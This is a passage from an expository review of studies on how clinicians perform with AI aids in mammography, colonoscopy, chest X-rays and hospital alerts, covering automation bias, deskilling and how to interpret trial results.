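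In the 2003 test, CAD marked barely half of the cancers, but sensitivity rose by ten points. The choice of cases probably explains the difference. A radiologist had already missed all of these cancers once, so a mark was more likely to point out something the reader had not seen. This is the overlap problem from the model of Amin and colleagues, and screening programmes could have measured it before buying CAD.

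The effect of CAD also depends on the reader's skill. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals had read 180 mammograms both with and without CAD, taking into account how difficult each cancer was and how well each reader could tell cancer from normal tissue. CAD helped the less discriminating readers with the easier cancers and hindered the most discriminating readers with the difficult ones. An average over all readers can conceal both effects. The finding is plausible because weak readers would have missed many of the difficult cancers anyway, whereas strong readers would have found some that CAD left unmarked. However, the analysis was exploratory and used old data, and research on other software suggests that the most skilled are not always the ones hindered.

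In 2025, Kim, Schramm and colleagues tested nine radiologists on brain scans, some with false AI marks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spots were normal in 19 of 30 judgements. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 judgements both times. But the AI also raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, so they gained most from its correct marks as well as losing most to its false ones. With only nine readers and twenty scans, the study is too small to settle how skill affects reliance in general. Two of the radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they doubted, for fear of legal trouble, a motive unrelated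 to skill or the quality of the software.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Newer software often suggests a diagnosis as well as a place to look. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when such a suggestion is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image was a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave participants a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

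| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced. A hospital testing an AI that is rarely wrong would hardly notice this difference. The two groups' overall accuracy would differ by about ten percentage points if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, but by less than four if 5% were. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic.

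The figures do not show how many of the errors the wrong advice caused. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists rated mammograms without AI, so the radiologists may have made some of the errors anyway. A rating one category away from the right one counted as an error, even though neighbouring categories do not always lead to different treatment. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the experiment establishes that AI suggestions can influence even radiologists with long experience, since more than half of their ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

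Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues have since made the missing comparison with real AI. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when the readers had the AI, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly. So the effect that the City group found with the old software persists with a modern product. If the new product misses fewer cancers, the harm will occur less often, but each miss may still make the radiologist more likely to miss the cancer too.

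For healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what might be expected from false marks. The AI put three marks on one normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the image unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, someone who knew only that the AI had marked the image, and not the scores, would have made the wrong forecast. This was a pilot study, and the readers always worked without the AI first, so practice may explain part of the change.

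Advice can have much less influence on people who have already committed to a judgement. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten trainee radiologists rate 223 breasts. Four weeks later the trainees saw their own ratings again together with the output of an AI system, and they changed only 9.7% of them. Of the breasts that experts had flagged as suspicious, the trainees flagged 72.0% the first time and 82.3% the second. No group took a second look without AI, so some of these corrections may have come from simply looking again. Warnings may also help. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger one with instructions reduced it.

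### A Swedish trial in which AI sorted the mammograms

The best results so far come from a trial that changed the radiologists' work along with their software. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read the rest, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' diagnostic reasoning, brings together the trial's three reports:

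| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, all 105,934 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the first report, the difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers concluded only that AI support had not reduced detection. With all the women included, detection was 29% higher, and the increase was clearly significant. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3% in the first report and 44.2% in the second. The standard method takes two readings per examination, so a reduction of that size implies that a single radiologist read nearly nine in ten of the examinations in the AI group.

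An increase in detection could mislead if radiologists were finding harmless cancers and still missing dangerous ones, so the latest report counted interval cancers. There were 12% fewer per 1,000 women with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that interval cancers did not become meaningfully more common while the radiologists did little more than half of the usual reading, but it did not show that they became rarer. Interval cancers in the AI group were somewhat less often invasive (75 cases, against 89) or large (38, against 48).

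AI support led to 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some were presumably dangerous tumours caught early, but others may never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

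MASAI differs from the American experience with CAD in many ways, so nobody can say how much of its success is due to a better model. Today's AI is more capable than the software of 1998. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of reading experiments in cancer imaging in which AI raised average sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. But many of those experiments used sets of images with unusually many cancers, and early CAD also did well in such tests.

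How the Swedish radiologists worked with the AI may have mattered just as much. American radiologists had to review several marks per woman, nearly all of them false, on top of their usual reading. The Swedish system reduced radiologists' work and directed the second radiologist's time to the examinations with the highest scores, where cancer was more common and a mark was more likely to be right. The American studies also mostly compared one radiologist using CAD with one radiologist without it, whereas MASAI compared the AI with a second radiologist. Even the old software had performed well against a second radiologist in Gromet's study.

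The radiologists also differed in how often they recalled women. In MASAI's first report they recalled 2.0% of women without AI and 2.2% with it, whereas the Americans in Lehman's data recalled around 9%. A radiologist who rarely recalls anyone may treat an AI mark differently from one who recalls one woman in eleven. MASAI could not separate the effect of the model from that of the workflow, because it had no third group in which two radiologists read every examination and the same AI only marked suspicious areas. A hospital that used the same AI in the American workflow would have little reason to expect MASAI's results.

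### Colonoscopy after AI becomes routine

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software highlights possible growths on the live video while the doctor is still searching.

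In randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in more patients when they used the software during colonoscopy. Repici and colleagues, in a trial of 685 patients summarised by Sánchez, found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Doctors with the software in Wang's trial found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than doctors without it in Repici's, presumably because the patients and doctors differed. The improvement in Repici's trial was mostly in growths smaller than a centimetre. Neither trial followed patients for long enough to show whether fewer of them developed cancer.

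Trials like these compare doctors with and without the software over a limited period. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a Polish study of a slower effect, the change in doctors' unaided performance as they get used to the software. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before the clinics introduced it with those performed without AI after it had become routine. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

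The fall fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who are out of practice. A doctor who expects a highlight may search the bowel wall less actively, and carry that habit into examinations without the aid. She might still recognise every adenoma she looks at but look at fewer of them, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. The distinction matters because a reminder might correct inattention, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

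Budzyń and colleagues observed clinics rather than assigning doctors at random to work with or without AI, so their results could have other explanations. Patients in the later period may have been younger or healthier, and so had fewer adenomas. Once AI is routine, the examinations still done without it may also be unusual, for instance if doctors reserve the software for the patients they consider most at risk. The clinics may have become busier, or something else may have changed. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. A group of doctors who never received the software, observed over the same months, would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

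Later evidence has not settled the question. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026, and his case for loss of skill in colonoscopy still rests on this one before-and-after study. He concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. He chose his sources selectively and worked alone, so he may have missed relevant evidence. The question also remains open in mammography, because MASAI compared ways of reading mammograms but did not test whether radiologists had become worse at working without AI.

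If the Polish result holds up, it makes the benefit of AI harder for hospitals to measure. Suppose doctors at a clinic find adenomas in 28% of patients before the software arrives and in 38% with it. A year later, they still find them in 38% with the software but in only 22% without it. A comparison of colonoscopies with and without the software would now show a benefit of 16 percentage points instead of ten, but only because the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas unaided. Patients would be no better off than a year earlier, and whenever the system failed, doctors would miss more adenomas than they did before it was introduced.

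A randomised trial could test whether using the software makes doctors worse at working without it. Some doctors would use it for a year while others worked without it, and then all would examine patients unaided. Repeating the test some months later would show whether doctors whose performance had declined recovered.

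## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with the same AI

In mammography and colonoscopy, the software, the patients and the way of working all changed from one study to the next, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from the doctors. An experiment with chest X-rays comes closer to isolating the doctors' effect, because every radiologist worked with the same AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford University's hospitals.

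The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each of a list of possible findings. The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

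Before they started, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, saw its output for fifty example patients and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions. They knew the AI used only the X-ray. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. They therefore understood the model better than many doctors understand the software they use.

Most participants (159) read each patient only once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. For the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

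For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so five experienced chest specialists judged every case, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. A radiologist who gave a probability of 30% for a finding that was present had an error of 0.7. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the specialists, who could all be wrong. The main results held under several other ways of deciding which findings were present, including one that kept only cases where the specialists' verdict was clear.

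### No gain on average

Agarwal and colleagues focused on two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. They compared the AI with the radiologists by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgement would have scored 0.88.

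When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. Yet their average error did not change significantly, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4.0%. This figure may slightly overstate the benefit of the history, because the specialists who set the reference standard had seen it too.

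Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding close to zero, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The AI also improved accuracy where radiologists had been unsure on their own and reduced it where they had been confident that a finding was absent. Someone who used the predictions perfectly would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

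### How the radiologists combined the evidence

A Bayesian reader, who combines evidence by the rules of probability, would begin with the log-odds from her own reading. She would then ask how much more likely the AI's prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent, given what she has already seen on the X-ray. The logarithm of that ratio is the new evidence, and she would add it to her log-odds. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for departures from this rule:

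log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

For the Bayesian reader, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to her own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. She may also treat the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both come from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a general form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

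The best-fitting version of the formula included both errors. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. That is close to the 0.285 estimated for the crowd workers in the ChatBench data.

Underweighting alone would have done no harm. A reader who moves too little still moves in the right direction, and the Bayesian reader would also have changed any decision that she changes. Neglecting the overlap, however, can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, and that a radiologist puts this patient's probability at 60% while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, it looks like evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights she would raise her probability to 67%. But suppose that the AI usually gives at least 50% when the finding is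 present and visible enough to make a radiologist suspicious. Then 30% is lower than she should expect from such an image, and she should lower her probability.

The radiologists' answers followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities on average than they had without it, whereas a Bayesian reader's would have fallen. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by what would happen if a reader took the AI's prediction as independent evidence:

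| If the reader treats the AI's evidence as independent, it points | Share of assessments | Change in radiologists' error with the AI | Change for a Bayesian reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too strongly | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes in the radiologists' error add up to almost exactly zero.

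The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI's was close to zero. This does not fit the alternative explanation that fear of lawsuits led them to let the AI raise their suspicions but never lower them. However, the researchers had not registered the comparison of formulas behind this account in advance, and the comparison assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in her reading that overlaps with the AI's. It also cannot show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had a wrong picture of the AI. More practice with the AI might correct a wrong picture, but the fifty examples evidently had not.

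### Dividing the cases

If radiologists gain nothing on average from seeing the predictions, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues devised a rule that uses the AI's probability to send each patient to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. The rule minimises the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient.

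For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, up to about 51%, and they should read most of these without the AI. When the AI's probability is close to zero, its predictions improve the radiologists' judgement, but the AI alone does better still. When its probability is middling, radiologists working without it do best. If the radiologists were Bayesian, the best division would be very different. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI alone would handle only 21% of cases, and radiologists would read most of the rest with its help.

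Nobody could have derived this division from the AI's test results, because it depends on how much radiologists improve or get worse at each level of the AI's probability. Nobody has yet tested it in a trial, either. The rule treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who examines an X-ray for one problem may notice another. Radiologists who know that the AI passes on only the doubtful cases may also read them differently.

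### Which radiologists benefited

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), most of the same research group looked for traits that would identify those who improved, using data on 140 of the participants and 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points for one radiologist to a reduction of 1.4 points for another. Without the AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could noticeably change how a radiologist ranked among her colleagues.

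Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted who benefited. When Yu and colleagues combined all three in one forecast, the radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. A perfect forecast would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 from one that got worse by 0.36. The margins of error around the 0.07 and 0.09 figures are about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience.

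Unaided skill is harder to use as a predictor because of regression to the mean. Two radiologists might both have a true average error of 10 points and be unaffected by the AI. On the unaided cases, one might have an error of 12 through bad luck and the other an error of 8 through good luck. If both then have an error of 10 with the AI, the first seems to have improved by two points and the second to have worsened by two. Any study that uses the same unaided readings to measure both skill and improvement will therefore tend to find that weak readers improve most.

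Yu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on their own data. When they measured unaided skill and improvement on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of improvement, and the relationship was highly significant. When they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, it was no longer significant. Unaided skill did predict how well a radiologist performed with the AI, because the better readers mostly remained better. A hospital could therefore use unaided skill to make a fair guess at which radiologists would be most accurate with the AI, but not at which ones the AI would help.

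A later analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), complicates the finding on skill. Martin used all 227 radiologists and also measured skill separately from improvement. He measured accuracy as yes-or-no agreement with the specialists, which rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. These percentages are high because most patients lack most of the 15 findings. He also measured calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.7 percentage points more from the AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.5 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

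Accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the link between skill and benefit and the link between calibration and benefit partly masked each other. When Martin did not account for calibration, the link between skill and benefit was weaker and fell just short of significance. His result is only suggestive, because neither link was significant in a subsample meant to match the 140 radiologists of the earlier study, and the calibration link was no longer significant under a finer measure of calibration. Both links are also small compared with the variation between patients.

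A radiologist's belief about the AI's accuracy may also matter, and years of experience are a poor proxy for that belief. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Its estimates suggest that people gave the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be.

### Novices and experts

Many people assume that AI helps novices most and that experts need little help, and some studies do report larger gains for beginners. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 78.3% of cases with AI and 75.4% without. The least experienced improved most, although the overall gain could have been due to chance.

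A test in which the AI never errs can make such help look safer than it is. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians in Turkey 20 chest X-rays, first without and then with AI marks for a collapsed lung. Every AI output was correct. In the subtle cases, the physicians recognised 54.8% of collapsed lungs at first. The share rose to 85.0% when it also included those they followed up with a scan after seeing the AI's output. Physicians at every level of seniority, including specialists, responded to the marks. But this measure could not fall, because a collapsed lung that a physician recognised at first still counted as recognised whatever she did after seeing the AI's output.

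Studies that include wrong advice show when AI feedback fails to help or does harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands, with an AI that was right in only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Each participant saw only three examinations, so the results are rough. The small study of brain scans by Kim and colleagues compared readers by experience more directly, and found that the least experienced gained most from correct marks and lost most to false ones.

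Experience could have failed to predict the overall benefit in the chest X-ray data because junior readers were more sensitive to both good and bad advice. Suppose that juniors gain 10 percentage points in accuracy when the AI is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, while seniors gain 2 and lose 6. If the AI is right 75% of the time, neither group gains anything overall. At 90%, juniors gain 6 points and seniors gain 1.2. At 60%, juniors lose 6 points and seniors lose 1.2. Predicting which group would benefit more therefore requires knowing how often the AI will be right on their cases, as well as how experienced the readers are.

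Yu and colleagues found that the size of the AI's error mattered. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, but this group had only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the first. The AI may also have made its worst mistakes on unusually difficult patients, so these figures do not isolate the effect of its advice.

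Experts resist wrong advice better than beginners but still sometimes follow it, as the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which even experts followed wrong AI advice after a warning that the system was unreliable. AI also does not necessarily bring juniors up to the level of their seniors. In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians with AI did less well than senior ones with AI, after adjustment for the type of scan.

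### From the experiment to the clinic

Low effort probably does not explain the results. Agarwal and colleagues' participants knew that no patient depended on their answers, but they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays, and offering a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The experiment still differed from clinical work, where radiologists write reports instead of moving sliders, may have earlier X-rays of the same patient to compare, carry legal responsibility, and may use one AI system for years. Most participants saw the AI's predictions for only 30 patients, and because the order of the conditions was random, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether people were getting better at using them.

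The radiologists also used an older AI, CheXpert, which dates from 2019. They saw its predictions only as percentages, with nothing to show where on the image the problem was. By early 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Some newer systems may help people judge their own answers. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists with AI support were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The number who met the study's standard for good calibration rose from two to eight of the eleven.

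AI systems that explain their suggestions can also mislead readers by making wrong suggestions more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (August 2026) describes a study in which Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues had ten readers judge 100 chest cases with suggestions and explanations from a language model. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion, but increased by 71% the odds that they would accept a wrong one. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong but well-argued diagnosis of a chest wall tumour. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. A hospital that replaced CheXpert with such a system could not assume that its radiologists would keep giving the AI a quarter of its proper weight.

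Even when similar radiologists use the same AI, a forecast for the group may be much better than a forecast for any one member. A company with hundreds of radiologists could reasonably expect CheXpert to leave their average accuracy almost unchanged, but could not tell any one of them whether her own accuracy would improve. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response on a representative set of patients before deciding whether to give her the AI.

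Such a test would have to be long. In Martin's data, the improvement per patient averaged 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.4. If one radiologist's results vary that much, she would have to read about 1,300 patients' X-rays both with and without the AI before an average-sized gain could be distinguished from chance. At just under three minutes per reading, that is about 120 hours of work. A gain or loss of two points would be detectable after about 85 patients, so a hospital could at least identify the radiologists whom the AI helps or harms most.

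## Hospital warnings that a patient is getting worse

A warning that a patient is getting worse reaches doctors and nurses in the middle of other work, whereas a radiologist who uses AI is already examining the image. The doctors and nurses have to decide whether to stop and act on the warning. Some warnings come from machine learning and others from a fixed rule. A hospital can know exactly when and why a fixed rule will produce a warning, which is about as well as anyone can understand a model.

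### A rule that anyone can check

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and they are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital as other patients. It has no symptoms of its own, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. But a routine blood test can reveal it, because creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, builds up in the blood.

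The usual rule for diagnosing acute kidney injury comes from an international guideline group, Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes. A patient has the condition if creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches 1.5 times its lowest value of the previous seven days. A rise from 1.0 on Monday to 1.3 on Wednesday meets the first criterion, and a slower rise from 0.8 to 1.2 over six days meets the second.

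Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, built this rule into the patient record system of six American hospitals. The software randomly assigned 6,030 patients who met the rule to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests appeared whenever a doctor or other clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. Clinicians who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours. In the usual care group, the software logged each alert without displaying it.

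The alert was correct, by its own definition of the condition, for 99.8% of the patients it flagged. The other 11 were flagged because of laboratory errors. Wilson and colleagues predicted that the alerts would improve patients' outcomes, and they made the trial large enough to detect a reduction of one fifth in the share who died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury within 14 days. That share was 21.3% with alerts and 20.9% without, a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

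Clinicians did notice the alerts. They added the diagnosis to the problem list of 70.0% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63.0% in the other group. Within a day they had ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%, and urine tests for 17.0%, compared with 14.9%. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups. So the alerts changed patients' records more than their care, and no treatment reliably reverses the condition. A correct warning can help only if the person who receives it did not already know about the problem and can do something useful about it.

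A second trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested an alert that clinicians could act on directly. The pop-up named drugs the patient was taking that might affect the kidneys and included a link for cancelling them. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% with the alert and 55.9% without it. Fewer patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse (23.1%, compared with 25.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. The alert made the least difference to anti-inflammatory painkillers, the drugs that guidelines most clearly advise stopping. Clinicians stopped them for 82% of patients with the alert and 79% without it, so most clinicians needed no reminder. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues,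 2024), a Chinese trial of 2,208 adults, combined an alert with recommended measures. This also changed patients' care but did not improve their outcomes.

### Deaths in the non-teaching hospitals

The average in the 2021 trial concealed a large difference between hospitals. Four of the six were teaching hospitals and two were not. The table gives deaths within 14 days:

| | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
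|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | – |

Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause, such as clinicians giving too much fluid in response to the alert. The result did not change when they allowed for fluids, other drugs, consultations with specialists, the type of clinician who received the alert, or how many other alerts the staff were getting. They could not test the remaining explanations. The pop-up may have distracted staff from something more urgent, or made them feel they had to act to avoid legal trouble. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes.

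The difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals may also be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they chose to divide them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and a few of those divisions may show a large difference by luck. The p-value for deaths in the non-teaching hospitals, 0.003, does not account for that choice. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied across all six hospitals, which does not depend on how they are grouped, gave a borderline p-value of 0.05.

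The overall figures are another reason to doubt that the alerts caused the extra deaths in the non-teaching hospitals. Judged by the usual-care death rate, the alert group had about 27 more deaths than expected in those hospitals and about 27 fewer in the teaching hospitals. When a trial finds no effect overall, an excess in one group of hospitals always comes with a shortfall in the others. Blaming the alerts for the extra deaths without also crediting them with the lives apparently saved in the teaching hospitals would need a justification, although the evidence for the saved lives is weaker. Adjusting for differences between the patients at the start also reduced the relative risk in the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58.

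Wilson and colleagues thought the finding was unlikely to be due to chance. Two years earlier, 8.6% of such patients had died at the non-teaching hospitals, the same as in the usual care group, so they argued that the usual care group had not simply been lucky. But they called the finding a hypothesis and said it was too early to attribute it to the hospitals' non-teaching status. They also wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than a hypothesis can support.

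Other studies make general harm unlikely. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) across the 12 studies that reported deaths, which covered 38,644 patients. But an average across studies cannot rule out harm at particular hospitals. The researchers had planned to include the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2023 trial, but the ethics board refused, so that trial could not retest the finding. The alert's effect varied even among the four teaching hospitals that took part (p = 0.03), which suggests that teaching status is at most a small part of the explanation.

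Chance therefore remains at least as plausible an explanation as harm. If the harm was real, no one could have predicted it from the creatinine rule, because all six hospitals used the same rule.

### When predictions mislead nurses

The kidney alert was so rarely wrong that the trial could not show how staff respond to wrong warnings. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied this with an AI that predicts emergencies. They published the research in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and an article about it for general readers the same year.

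The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, both or neither. The AI was accurate on some patients and badly misleading on others.

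*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) rounds these figures to a 50% to 60% gain and a loss of over 100%.

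Both percentages are changes in participants' performance compared with working without AI, not percentages of patients. Participants did better the more concern they reported for emergency patients and the less they reported for the others. Suppose that a group without AI rates its concern for emergency patients three points higher, on average, than for stable ones. If that gap were the score, a 60% gain would widen it to 4.8 points, a 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would leave the group more worried about the stable patients by 0.6 points. The gap is a simplified substitute for the study's own measure, but it fits the finding that participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

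The AI's wrong predictions were often about patients whom the nurses judged easily without help. These predictions cancelled the nurses' advantage, although anyone who had tested the nurses and the AI separately would have expected them to make up for each other's weaknesses.

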